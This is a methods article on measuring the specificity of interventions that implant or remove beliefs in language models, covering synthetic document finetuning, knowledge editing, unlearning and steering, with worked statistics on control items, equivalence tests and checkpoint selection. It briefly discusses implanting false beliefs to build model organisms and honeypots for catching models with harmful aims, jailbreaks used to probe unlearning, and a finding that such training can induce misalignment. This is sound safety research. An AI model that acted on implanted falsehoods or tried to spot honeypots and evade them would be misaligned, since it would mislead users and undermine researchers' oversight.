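# Specificity margins: how to tell whether an intervention on a language model targets one belief or general knowledge

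## One belief or general knowledge: the question and the basic terms

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. It learns many facts from the large body of writing it is trained on, and researchers can later change one of these facts in the model. They can train the model further, change its weights (the numbers set by training), or alter its activations (the numbers computed while it runs). An *intervention* is any deliberate change of this sort. To find out whether an intervention changed one belief or disturbed the model's general knowledge, researchers compare its effect on questions about that belief with its effect on questions whose answers should have stayed the same. The difference between the two effects is the *specificity margin*. This name is not standard, and papers use "specificity", "locality", "selectivity" or "specificity gap" instead.

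Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, on invented documents with false advice about baking cakes. According to the documents, a baker should heat the oven to 450 °F instead of the usual 350 °F and put frozen butter in the batter. After training, the model gave this false advice when asked about cakes.

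There are two possible explanations. Either the training changed the model's belief about cakes and left the rest of its knowledge intact, or thousands of documents confidently stating false things made the model worse at telling true from false in general, and the researchers saw this only for cakes because that was what they tested. A change in the specific belief and a general decline can also happen together. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a post that repeats the cake training on smaller models, reports that belief in the false advice went up while the gap between true and false statements in general shrank.

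The target score alone is not enough to tell whether an intervention changed one belief or general knowledge. Suppose a test has a hundred differently worded questions about cakes, each offering 350 °F and 450 °F, and the model picks 450 °F five times before the training and ninety times after it. A model that has learned only the false temperature would give this result, but so would a model that has learned to choose whichever option contradicts common advice. The second model would also get the boiling point of water wrong. The cake questions would not reveal this, even if there were more of them or the model got a perfect score, because the false belief and the bad habit lead to the same answer on every one.

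### Why the rest of the model matters

Researchers implant false beliefs mostly to see how a model acts on them. Wang and colleagues list model organisms (models with a deliberate flaw, built for study) and honeypots (situations in which a model with harmful aims would give itself away) as uses. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, the safety organisation Apollo Research reports using the technique "quite a bit". Suppose a model behaves worse once it believes that nobody reads its output. The researcher can attribute the difference to the belief only if the altered model and the original are otherwise comparable.

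Wang and colleagues tolerate some loss of capability in model organisms and honeypots, but none in unlearning, where the altered model is meant to stay useful. Tolerating a loss of a few points on a mathematics test seems reasonable, but less so if the loss could itself produce the behaviour under study, such as a weaker ability to tell what is real.

Corrections of outdated facts run the same risk. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, present editing as a substitute for retraining that takes less computation. It can serve as one only if the model's other facts survive the edit. A true correction may be no safer than a false one, because, as *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) points out, a model cannot distinguish true updates from false ones when both contradict its earlier knowledge. In that paper's experiments on recent news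 events, training a model to give answers that contradicted its beliefs could induce misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions.

### Four kinds of intervention

*Synthetic document finetuning* trains a model further on documents that another language model wrote. Wang and colleagues begin with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the chosen claim is true, and extract key facts from it. For each key fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it, then plans, writes and revises individual documents. The target model then learns to predict about 40,000 of these documents word by word, much as it first learned from ordinary text.

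This procedure does not confine the change to the claim. The documents share a style, a confident tone and a disagreement with what the model learned earlier, and training can teach the model any of these. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, put a fixed tag in front of each synthetic document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, because otherwise the model mentioned the implanted fact too readily when answering unrelated questions. The form of training also matters. Wang and colleagues saw little loss of capability in Haiku and in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, but large drops in OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They attribute the drops to OpenAI's finetuning service, which required them to present each document as a chatbot's reply. Training in that form also implanted the beliefs more strongly, so better target scores came with greater losses of capability.

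*Knowledge editing*, in the narrow sense, changes a stored fact by making a small, computed change to selected weights. Zhang and colleagues use the term more widely, to include methods that only supply the new fact in the prompt. Each layer of a language model has two main components, and the usual rationale for editing is that one of them, the feed-forward layer, acts as a kind of memory. Patterns in the input activate "keys", each key has a "value" that makes certain next words more probable, and the feed-forward layer outputs the weighted sum of the active values. An edit alters the weights so that the pattern for one subject leads to a new answer. For example, Slocum and colleagues used an editing method called AlphaEdit to change "the optimal temperature for cake baking is 350F" to 450F.

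Changing weights to edit one fact is risky because any other input that activates those weights gets an altered output too. Zhang and colleagues also found that methods for locating a fact tend to pick out the weights connected with the entity rather than the whole fact, so an edit could also alter what the model says about other facts involving that entity. They note that some researchers doubt whether these neurons "store" knowledge at all.

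*Unlearning* is training that aims to remove chosen knowledge and keep the rest. The direct method is to make the unwanted text less probable. Wang and colleagues instead tried to overwrite the knowledge by training Haiku on incorrect information about four dangerous subjects, including how to make ricin and how to make methamphetamine. When they then used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it normally refuses, the model almost always gave the incorrect information. Dangerous knowledge overlaps with harmless knowledge, so a model that loses knowledge of one synthesis may also lose some ordinary chemistry. The models with false beliefs about ricin and methamphetamine did no worse on the college chemistry part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Wang and colleagues claim only preliminary evidence on whether the models remain reliable on harmless topics close to the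 dangerous ones.

*Steering* adds a vector to a model's activations, or removes one, while the model runs, without changing its weights. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) took the vector from the difference between a finetuned model's activations and the original model's on unrelated text. Adding it made the model write about the subject of the finetuning, which in one case was cake baking. But the researcher adds the vector regardless of the conversation's topic, and it may encode more than the one belief. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, whose methods *What happens when you train models on false facts* adopts, found a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. Shifting activations along it changed which statements a model treated as true. If a steering vector for one false claim points even partly in that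 direction, it will also shift the model's judgement of every other claim.

### What counts as a belief

Whether language models have beliefs in the way people do is an open question, but we can measure an intervention without answering it. Here, a *belief* is a model's stable preference for one answer to a factual question over the alternatives, across wordings and tasks. Wang and colleagues use nearly the same definition: behaving consistently with a fact in a wide range of contexts. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives some empirical support for using the word this way. It finds that a single underlying belief state can predict a model's different outputs well for highly capable models, though not necessarily for early ones. It adds that a sceptic could accept all of this and still refuse to call the state a belief.

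"Stable" is the most demanding part of the definition. Slocum and colleagues look for three signs that a belief is deeply implanted. First, it should generalise, so that a model that believes the false cake temperature also uses it when writing code for a smart oven. Second, it should persist when the model is challenged or reasons for longer. Third, its internal representation should resemble that of genuine knowledge. An implanted belief can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. Wang and colleagues trained Haiku on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model then used the cube law in a physics problem, but recognised the square law as true when given descriptions of both.

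A model can also appear to believe a claim when it is only role-playing. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* instructed Llama 3.3 70B, without any training, to pretend that a false claim about honey spoiling was true. The model scored 100% on all four question-based measures used by Wang and colleagues, and it almost perfectly resisted two added prompts meant to bring back the truth. Slocum and colleagues had more success telling role-play from belief. In debate with a second model, beliefs that came only from a persuasive prompt often collapsed, while beliefs from synthetic documents mostly held. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) still regards beliefs from synthetic documents as open to the same doubts about role-play and context.

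### Reading out a belief

*Accuracy* is the share of items on which the model gives the answer that counts as correct. When Wang and colleagues implant a falsehood, they count the inserted answer as correct, so a rise in accuracy means a stronger false belief. Their simplest test is a multiple-choice question with four options. For open questions, a second language model judges whether the answer fits the false account or the true one. Refusals can distort the result. On questions about news events, the original model declined to answer around half the time, and the finetuned model about a fifth of the time. The scores include only the answers given, so the figures from before and after finetuning don't cover exactly the same questions.

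The *probability of an answer* is a finer measure than the answer itself, because it can change long before the model chooses a different answer. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, ask a model whether a named thing is real or fictional, begin the answer with "It is", and record the probability the model assigns to "real" as the next word. Because wording affects this probability, they average over three wordings and three system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation).

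A *preference between two answers* compares the probability of the false answer with that of the true one and leaves out all others. If a model gives 450 °F a probability of 0.30 and 350 °F a probability of 0.10, it prefers the false answer three to one, though most of the probability is on other answers. Wang and colleagues test preference with a question that offers the true and the false claim side by side. In a stricter version, the model reads a full description of the world under each claim and reasons about which world is more likely to be real. Scores on the stricter version fell steadily as the implanted claims became less plausible.

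A *probe* is a linear classifier on the model's activations, and it does not depend on what the model writes. The simplest kind, the mass-mean probe, needs a set of statements with known truth values. Let μ_T be the average activation on the true statements and μ_F the average on the false ones. The probe's direction is

w = μ_T − μ_F

and for a new statement with activation *a* the probe returns σ(wᵀa), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues built such a probe from 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between English and Spanish. It reached an average accuracy of 0.95 on simple statements about cities and about which of two numbers is larger, and they then applied it to the implanted claims.

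A probe can become unreliable after finetuning, which may change the activations it reads. *What happens when you train models on false facts* therefore refits its probes after training. A high probe value also doesn't prove that the model represents a claim in the same way as genuine knowledge. Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary probes classed most implanted falsehoods as true, but probes whose training examples included implanted facts could still identify all but the most plausible falsehoods. They add that a model may represent a claim differently without disbelieving it, for instance because synthetic documents use unusual words.

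### From the measurement to the conclusion

A *targeted item* is a question or statement that tests the belief in question, and a *control item* is one whose answer the intervention should not change. The *target effect* is the change in score on the targeted items from before the intervention to after it, and the *control effect* is the same change for the control items. A large specificity margin shows only that scores changed more on the targeted items than on the control items. A researcher needs five premises to draw a conclusion about the intervention from that difference.

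1. **The targeted items measure the belief.** The target effect reflects a new preference for one answer, and not role-play, guesswork or the loss of the old answer.
2. **The controls should not change.** If only the target belief has changed, the right answer to every control item is the same as before. A question about how long a baker's oven takes to cool does not qualify, since a hotter oven takes longer.
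3. **General damage would hit both sets equally.** Subtracting the control effect removes the damage from the target effect only if the damage is the same size in both. If the control items cover much better-known facts, damage may show up mainly in the targeted items and look like specificity.
4. **The score would register damage.** If a model's probability for the right answer drops from 0.99 to 0.60, a score that records only the chosen answer stays the same.
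5. **No untargeted intervention would give the same pattern.** An equal amount of training on some other subject must not produce a similar margin on the same items.

**Conclusion:** the intervention was specific. It changed this belief and left the model's general knowledge as it was.

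## How the specificity margin is defined and how uncertain it is

### The formula and its signs

To compute a specificity margin, researchers put the same targeted and control items to the model before and after the intervention and score every answer. Suppose the intervention should remove a belief, as in unlearning. An item then scores 1 if the model gives the correct answer and 0 if it does not, and the change on item *i* is

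d_i = score before − score after

so a loss counts as positive. The target effect T is the average of d_i over the targeted items, the control effect C is its average over the control items, and the specificity margin is

M = T − C

If accuracy falls by 38 percentage points on the targeted items and by 3 on the control items, the margin is 35 points.

When the intervention implants a belief, an item scores 1 if the model gives a particular false answer. Success raises this score, so d_i becomes the score after minus the score before. For targeted items the false answer is the implanted one, and for control items the researcher has to pick one in advance, such as 50 °C for the boiling point of water. In the earlier example of a hundred cake questions, the model chose 450 °F five times before training and ninety times after, so T is 85 points. If the rate of preselected false answers to the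 control questions rises from 4% to 7%, C is 3 points and the margin is 82 points.

The two conventions are easy to mix by accident. A researcher might record a rise of 85 points in false answers about cakes and a change of −3 points in accuracy on the controls, then calculate the margin as 85 − (−3) = 88. This wrongly adds the damage to the controls to the margin. With two options per question, every lost true answer is a new false one, so the researcher can count the change on the controls as a 3-point rise in false answers and get a margin of 82. With four options or open answers, a model can stop giving the true answer without giving the false one, so a fall in accuracy may not match the rise in false answers. The choice between probabilities and log-odds also affects the margin when the two sets of items start from different levels of confidence.

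### A difference in differences

The margin is one before-and-after difference minus another. Economists call this estimator *difference in differences* and use it to study policies that were not assigned at random. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, explain it with the American states that expanded Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. Suppose the share of people with insurance rose by 8 points in those states and by 3 points in the others. If the expanding states would also have gained 3 points without the policy, the policy added 5 points.

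That "if" is the *parallel trends* assumption: without the treatment, the average outcome in both groups would have changed by the same amount. The groups may start from different levels. For a language model, the assumption is that without a targeted effect, both sets of items would have changed alike. To see what happens when it fails, split the change on each item into a general part g_i, which any item can suffer, and a targeted part τ_i, which is zero for control items. Averaging over each set gives

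M = (average τ) + (average g on targeted items − average g on control items)

The margin equals the targeted effect only if the second bracket is zero. Suppose an intervention has no targeted effect, but general damage causes a drop of 15 points on obscure targeted facts and 5 points on well-known control facts. The result is a spurious margin of 10 points.

No measurement on the altered model can confirm the assumption. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) calls it untestable because the treated group's outcome without treatment is unobservable. Similarly, researchers cannot observe how the targeted items would change under general damage alone. Economists often check whether the two groups moved in parallel before the policy began. Roth and colleagues warn that this check often has too little statistical power to find a difference, and that proceeding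 only when it passes introduces another bias. Researchers who alter language models cannot run this check, because a model with fixed weights has no trend before the intervention, so their nearest substitute is a control intervention.

The comparison with Medicaid is also imperfect because some states never expanded it, whereas the control questions go to the same altered model as the targeted ones. *Using Negative Control Outcomes and Difference-in-Differences Analysis to Estimate Treatment Effects* offers a closer parallel. It studies the cystic fibrosis drug ivacaftor in a group where every patient took it. With no untreated patients to compare, the study uses negative control outcomes, which play the same role as control questions for a language model. The drug does not affect these outcomes, but they are related to other variables in the same way as the outcome of interest.

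Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) review such outcomes in *Negative controls* and are sceptical of drawing conclusions about the target from the control. They call the assumption that both have the same bias "restrictive and probably unrealistic", and point out that two opposing biases can cancel and leave a control result near zero. This could easily happen with finetuning, which might erase some facts while making the model better at answering in the required format. Accuracy on the controls would then stay level even though the model had lost knowledge.

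Researchers can still calculate how badly the assumption would have to fail to change the conclusion, and Roth and colleagues describe several methods for doing this in economics. For language models, a simple version is to assume that general damage is *k* times as large on the targeted items as on the controls, so the targeted effect is T − kC. If the target effect T is 38 points and the control effect C is 3, the targeted effect is still 29 points when k is 3, and k would have to be nearly 13 to reduce it to zero. This calculation requires both T and C, which can't be recovered from the margin alone.

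### Why the margin should never stand alone

Four made-up results show how much the subtraction hides. All figures are losses in percentage points.

| Target effect | Control effect | Margin | Ratio | A plausible reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 40 | undefined | The model lost the targeted knowledge and little else |
| 60 | 20 | 40 | 3 | A targeted loss on top of serious general damage |
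| 40 | 40 | 0 | 1 | Heavy damage with no sign of targeting |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | The intervention did almost nothing |

If general damage is equal across the two sets, a model that loses 40 points on the targeted items and none on the controls shows the same targeted effect as a model that loses 60 and 20. But the 20-point control loss means that the intervention also damaged the second model's general knowledge. The second model's margin is also more fragile. If general damage were three times as large on the targeted items as on the controls, it would account for the whole 60-point loss. The first model's margin would not change under any such ratio, because its control loss is zero. A margin of zero is also ambiguous, because both a ruined model and an untouched one can have it.

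A ratio of the two effects seems a natural alternative, and it has a precedent in epidemiology. *Leveraging specificity for causal inference in observational studies* (Miao, 2025) quotes the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who argued in 1965 that an association confined to one disease is better evidence of a cause than one spread over many. In his example, if other causes of death rise by 10, 20 or even 50% in smokers while lung cancer rises by 900 to 1,000%, the association with smoking is specific in its magnitude. Hill compared each increase with its own baseline. Absolute increases can rank the diseases in the opposite order. If one disease kills 1,000 in every 100,000 people and another kills 10, a 20% rise in the first adds 200 deaths, while multiplying the second disease's death rate by ten adds 90.

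For language models, the ratio T/C has two drawbacks. It is the same for losses of 40 and 40 as for losses of 2 and 2, so it hides the size of the effects even more than the margin does. It is also unstable when the control effect is near zero, which is the result researchers hope for. If the target loss is 38 points, the ratio is 38 with a control loss of 1 point but 13 with a control loss of 3 points, and that difference in control loss may be only two questions out of a hundred. The ratio's one use is as the value of *k* at which general damage could explain the entire target loss.

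Reporting both effects avoids these problems, and the margin can be calculated from them. Miao also reports that many later authors considered Hill's criterion invalid as a general rule. Smoking, for example, causes lung cancer and many other diseases. Similarly, a control loss of 20 points means that the intervention affected other things, but it may still have affected its target.

### The standard error for paired items

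The items in a test are a sample, so another hundred questions on the same subject would give somewhat different effects. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test's questions as random draws from a much larger imaginary pool. The *standard error* measures how far an average over the sampled questions typically lies from the average over the whole pool.

Since the model answers the same items before and after the intervention, the calculation should use the change on each item:

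SE = √(Var(d) / n)

where n is the number of items. This is more precise than treating the two rounds as separate samples, because

Var(d) = Var(before) + Var(after) − 2 Cov(before, after)

and the covariance is large when the model finds the same items easy both times. For two models whose scores vary equally and correlate at 0.5, pairing cuts the variance of the difference in half. A model and its own edited copy should usually agree much more closely than that.

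For answers that are simply right or wrong, researchers need only two counts. Let b be the number of items that go from right to wrong and c the number that go from wrong to right. Then d_i is 1 for b items, −1 for c items and 0 for the rest. The changes add up to b − c and their squares add up to b + c, which gives

effect = (b − c) / n

SE² = [(b + c) − (b − c)² / n] / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose that of 100 control items, 6 change from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right. The net loss is 3 points, and SE² is (9 − 0.09) / 9,900 = 0.0009, so the standard error is also 3 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the net loss, from about −3 to 9 points. Of 100 targeted items, 40 change from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, a net loss of 38 points with a standard error of 5.3.

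The two sets contain different items, so their sampling errors are independent and their squares add:

SE(M) = √(SE(T)² + SE(C)²) = √(5.3² + 3.0²) ≈ 6.1 points

| | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss (points) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted items (100) | 40 | 2 | 38 | 5.3 | 28 to 48 |
| Control items (100) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | −3 to 9 |
| Margin | | | 35 | 6.1 | 23 to 47 |

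The margin is clearly positive, but the interval for the control effect includes a loss of 8 points, which would be serious damage if it extended to everything the model knows. Adding control items would make the estimate of the control effect much more precise but would barely improve that of the margin, so a researcher who looks only at the margin has little reason to write more of them. With 1,000 control items and the same rates of change, the standard error of the control effect would drop from 3.0 to 0.9 points, while that of the margin would drop only from 6.1 to 5.4.

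The counts b and c are worth reporting alongside the net loss. If 20 of 100 control items go from right to wrong and another 20 go from wrong to right, the net loss is zero, but the intervention has changed the outcome on 40 items.

These intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent draws follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with a known true accuracy and found that with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data many times, also contained it less than 95% of the time. If no control answer changes, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty. Observing no losses in 100 items is compatible at the 95% level with a true loss rate of up to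 3%, and observing none in 20 items is compatible with a rate of up to 14%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, or the Wilson interval for a single accuracy, when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

Random sampling of answers adds noise too. A model that answers at random between two options will seem to lose some facts and gain others even if it hasn't changed. Miller suggests reading the probability of the answer directly where possible, and otherwise asking each question several times and averaging. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cut the smallest difference the test could reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Ten answers to one question still count as one item, so *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, treats repeated answers to an item as a cluster.

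### "No significant drop on the controls"

People often argue that an intervention preserved general knowledge by reporting that the controls did not drop significantly. That report would be accurate in the worked example. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong data, compares the 6 losses with the 3 gains. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake favour a "mid-p" version for small and moderate samples in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013). It gives a p-value of 0.34 here, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

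But this test would probably have missed moderate damage. If the true loss were 5 points, with about 9 in 100 answers changing, a test with 100 control items would miss it about six times in ten. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, a non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that there is one but the sample was too small or too variable to reveal it.

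Relying on such a result even rewards weak tests. With 1,000 control items and the same rates as before (60 losses and 30 gains), the net loss is still 3 points, but the 95% interval now runs from about 1.2 to 4.9 and excludes zero. The intervention would therefore fail a "no significant drop" standard on this test but pass it on the smaller one, even though the loss rate is the same.

An *equivalence test* presumes a meaningful effect unless the data show otherwise. The researcher first sets a tolerance, the largest control loss that would be too small to matter, and then checks whether the data rule out a larger one. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual procedure, which uses two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that the true effect is at or above the upper tolerance, and the other tests the hypothesis that it is at or below the lower one. If the researcher can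 reject both at the 5% level, the effect is considered too small to matter. Checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the tolerance leads to the same decision. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on its own side.

With a tolerance of 5 points either way, the 100 control items fail the equivalence test because their 90% interval runs from −1.9 to 7.9. The result is neither statistically different from zero nor equivalent to it, which Lakens calls undetermined. The 1,000 items pass, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.6. They show a real loss of less than 5 points, which is a much more useful finding than a non-significant drop.

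A researcher who claims only that knowledge did not decline can run just the test against the upper tolerance. To claim that nothing else changed, the researcher also needs to test for gains, because an unexplained improvement on the controls is a side effect too.

Researchers have to set the tolerance before they see the data. Otherwise, a researcher who saw that the interval ended at 7.9 could choose a tolerance of 8 points and claim that the small test had shown preservation. Tomek and colleagues illustrate a better way to choose it with a drug that halves the force of a muscle, which a rise in acidity of about 0.3 pH units might explain. They set the tolerance at 0.1 pH units, so that passing the test rules out acidity as a sufficient explanation. Someone studying how a false belief affects a model's behaviour could likewise estimate how much general damage would produce the same behaviour,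 and set the tolerance well below that.

Lakens also proposes that, when theory gives no guidance, researchers use the smallest effect their sample can reliably test, but this is a poor rule for control items because it gives the loosest tolerance to the researcher with the fewest items. With 100 items, 9% of answers changing and no true loss, a test with 80% power would need a tolerance of nearly 9 points. It is better to choose the tolerance first and then calculate how many items are needed. Under the same conditions, a tolerance of 5 points takes about 310 items and a tolerance of 2 points about 1,900. If the true loss is 3 points, showing that it is below 5 takes about 1,400 items, even if only the upper tolerance is tested.

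Penning de Vries and Groenwold point out that a small bias in the control outcome can accompany a large bias in the outcome of interest. A larger sample does not remove this problem. A 2-point loss on the control items may not matter if the targeted items are equally robust, but it does if they are ten times as fragile.

Some authors call the tolerance in an equivalence test the "margin", but this is different from the specificity margin. Xu and Sun (2026) use the word this way in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They built steering vectors meant to make three open models reason like a Kantian or like a utilitarian, and scored every response for both kinds of reasoning from 0 to 1. Their "selectivity", the change in the intended score minus the change in the competing one, is close to a specificity margin, and they note that it has the form of a difference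 in differences. Their "margin" is a tolerance of 1/12. They used the equivalence test to show that specificity was absent. For all six settings in each model, the average advantage of a vector over its competitor was reliably below 1/12, while instructing the model to use one framework gave a selectivity between 0.74 and 0.98.

### Many questions about one fact

The standard errors so far assume that every item is an independent draw. Researchers often write ten questions about each control fact, and if the model loses the fact, it may get all ten wrong. A hundred questions about ten facts then contain much less information than a hundred questions about separate facts.

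Survey statisticians measure the cost with the *design effect*. If each fact has m questions and the changes on two questions about the same fact correlate at ρ, the variance grows by a factor of roughly

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the 100 control items are ten questions on each of ten facts, and ρ is 0.5. The variance is then 5.5 times as large, and the standard error rises from 3 to 7 points. The interval for the control effect was −3 to 9 and is now about −11 to 17, which is too wide to rule out serious damage to knowledge of the control facts.

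The value of ρ varies widely across real tests. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew 100 problems from a mathematics test that produces many variants of each problem template. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with ten variants each. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. The correlation was around 0.74 within a template, but only about 0.04 among programming tasks from the same software repository. Miller found that accounting for clusters tripled the standard error on one reading test and raised it by a tenth on another. Researchers therefore have to estimate ρ for their own control items, and for the *changes* in score rather than the scores themselves.

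One remedy is to resample whole facts, with all their questions, when computing the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases. This method needs a fair number of facts to work. In Qiu's experiments, intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, and the corresponding intervals never contained it with a single software repository. It is usually better to write one question on each of a hundred control facts than ten questions on each of ten facts.

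The targeted items pose a harder problem because, in a study of one belief, they all concern the same fact. They form a single cluster, so the researcher cannot use them to estimate how much the effect would differ for another belief. The interval of 28 to 48 points in the worked example still supports a narrow claim about how this model would answer other questions on this belief, but not a claim about the method, such as "this kind of editing is specific". To support that broader claim, the researcher has to alter many beliefs, compute a margin for each, and treat the belief as the unit of analysis. Roth and colleagues likewise advise clustering standard errors in policy studies at the level at which the treatment is independently assigned.

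### Variation between training runs

The standard errors above measure only how the margin would vary with other test items. The margin would also vary if the researcher repeated the finetuning with the documents in a different order, or with newly written documents, because each run would produce a different model. Testing one altered model, even on a million items, doesn't measure this variation.

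The direct way to estimate the variation between runs is to repeat the intervention. Suppose five runs, tested on the same items, give margins of 35, 28, 41, 22 and 34 points. Their mean is 32 and their standard deviation is 7.2, so the standard error of the mean is 3.2. The 95% interval extends from 23 to 41, using a multiplier larger than 1.96 because there are only five runs. This interval leaves out variation from the choice of items, since every run was tested on the same ones. A claim about the method in general has to allow for variation in both runs and items.

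Researchers should compute the margin separately for each run before averaging. A run that changes the weights more may cause larger losses on both the target and control sets, and subtracting one loss from the other removes part of that shared variation. Treating the two effects as independent across runs gives the wrong uncertainty. Researchers should also report the pair of effects for each run, because an average can hide a bad one. If four runs have a control loss near zero and a fifth has a loss of 20 points, the average is about 4 points, which may look acceptable, but anyone who uses the method will get a single model, and it could be one with a 20-point loss.

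A check that takes less work is to run the measurement twice on an unaltered model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a null test, on two samples from the same model. Any apparent effect must come from sampling or scoring the answers. The test gives a lower bound on the noise, but it cannot show how much results vary between finetuning runs.

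### Choosing the best checkpoint

During finetuning, researchers usually save the model at several points, called checkpoints. They may also try several learning rates, or several layers and strengths for a steering vector. Reporting only the highest margin among these versions tends to overstate specificity, because the version with the highest margin tends to be one that both works well and scored well by chance on these particular items.

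Suppose ten versions all have a true margin of 35 points, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 6.1 points. The highest of the ten measured margins will average about 44, which is about 9 points too high. Checkpoints from one run answer the same questions and resemble one another, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller. With a correlation of 0.75, it is still about 5 points. Luck on either set of items can raise a margin, so the version with the highest margin will tend to have a measured control loss smaller than its true loss. That measured loss is then used as evidence that the intervention preserved general knowledge.

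Xu and Sun tuned their steering vectors on four moral dilemmas. Three settings passed a rule for usefulness, raising the intended score by 0.09, 0.09 and 0.10. On eight new dilemmas, the same settings lowered the score by 0.07, 0.06 and 0.02, though the samples are very small.

Discarding every version with a significant control loss and reporting the rest causes a related bias. Among versions with equal true damage, this keeps the ones that happened to score well on the control items. Roth and colleagues describe the same bias in economics when researchers proceed only with data that pass a preliminary test.

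Claims that one version is more specific than another need a correction for the number of comparisons. Ten checkpoints form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equal, about two of those pairs would still differ "significantly" at the 5% level by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) gives a single statistical model that handles shared questions and clusters for any number of language models.

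The margin is also a poor measure to maximise. A version that loses 62 points on the target and 20 on the controls has a margin of 42, higher than the 40 of a version that loses 40 on the target and none on the controls. It is safer to choose the version with the largest target effect among those whose control loss stays within the tolerance, and to report figures from a different set of items than the one used to choose it.

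The fresh control items must concern different facts, not just new wordings of the old ones. In a first analysis, Qiu mistakenly reused questions by splitting problem templates within each level of difficulty. The same original question appeared at several levels, so at least 28 of the roughly 35 questions in the first set also appeared in the second. The targeted belief is a single fact, so researchers can hold back only wordings and tasks that they didn't use to choose the checkpoint.

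## Lost knowledge and replaced belief in the target score

A target effect of 38 points shows that the model's answers changed, but not why. On any question that went from right to wrong, the model may have lost the fact and started guessing, adopted a rival answer, refused, or failed to answer in the required format. Accuracy falls by the same amount in each case. A researcher who wants to implant a belief needs the model to adopt a rival answer, while one who only wants it to forget a fact needs it to guess.

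### Comparing the score with chance

Questions with two options can separate lost knowledge from a replaced belief, because a model that guesses gets about half of them right. Suppose that after the intervention the model holds the true answer on a share h of the questions, holds the rival answer on a share r, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is

A = h + (1 − h − r) / 2 = 1/2 + (h − r) / 2

A model that has lost every fact scores 50%, and one that holds the rival answer on every question scores 0%. If accuracy falls from 95% to 10%, the model must hold the rival answer on 80 to 90% of the questions. If it falls from 95% to 57%, that share could be anything from 0 to 43%.

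The test has four steps.

1. Offer the true answer and the answer that the intervention aims to implant. A model that believes in 450 °F has no reason to score below chance when the options are 350 °F and 250 °F.
2. Measure accuracy before the intervention. It should be close to 100%, since a model that was already guessing had no belief to lose.
3. Measure accuracy afterwards and compare it with 50%. On 100 independent questions, pure guessing gives a score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases, so a score of 57% is compatible with lost knowledge.
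4. If the score is near 50%, look at the probability of the true answer on each question. Values near 0.5 throughout suggest that the model has lost the fact. If half the values are near 0 and half near 1, the model holds different answers under different wordings.

A hundred wordings of one question are not independent, so a model that has forgotten the right baking temperature may lean slightly towards 450 °F and choose it every time. It would then score 0% without holding any firm belief. Step 4 also helps identify this case, because a slight lean gives 450 °F a probability just above 0.5.

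A model that doesn't know the fact may also score above or below 50% if one answer sounds more plausible to it. Slocum and colleagues implanted false accounts of news events that happened after the model's training data ended, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria. The real events were surprising, so the unaltered model already tended to favour the false accounts. A score well below 50% on such questions is evidence of an implanted belief only if the score was higher before the intervention.

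### Position bias and a third option

A model may favour an option because of its place in the list. Suppose an intervention leaves the belief alone but makes the model always choose the first option. If the true answer comes first in half of the questions, the model scores 50% and seems to have lost the fact. If the true answer comes first in only a fifth, the model scores 20% and seems to have adopted the rival answer. Balancing the order keeps this bias from looking like a replaced belief, but it can still look like lost knowledge.

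It is better to ask every question with the options in both orders and score the two answers as a pair. A model that holds an answer chooses it both times. A model that always takes the first option is right once and wrong once on every pair. A model that guesses at random is, on average, right twice on a quarter of the pairs, wrong twice on another quarter, and right once on the remaining half.

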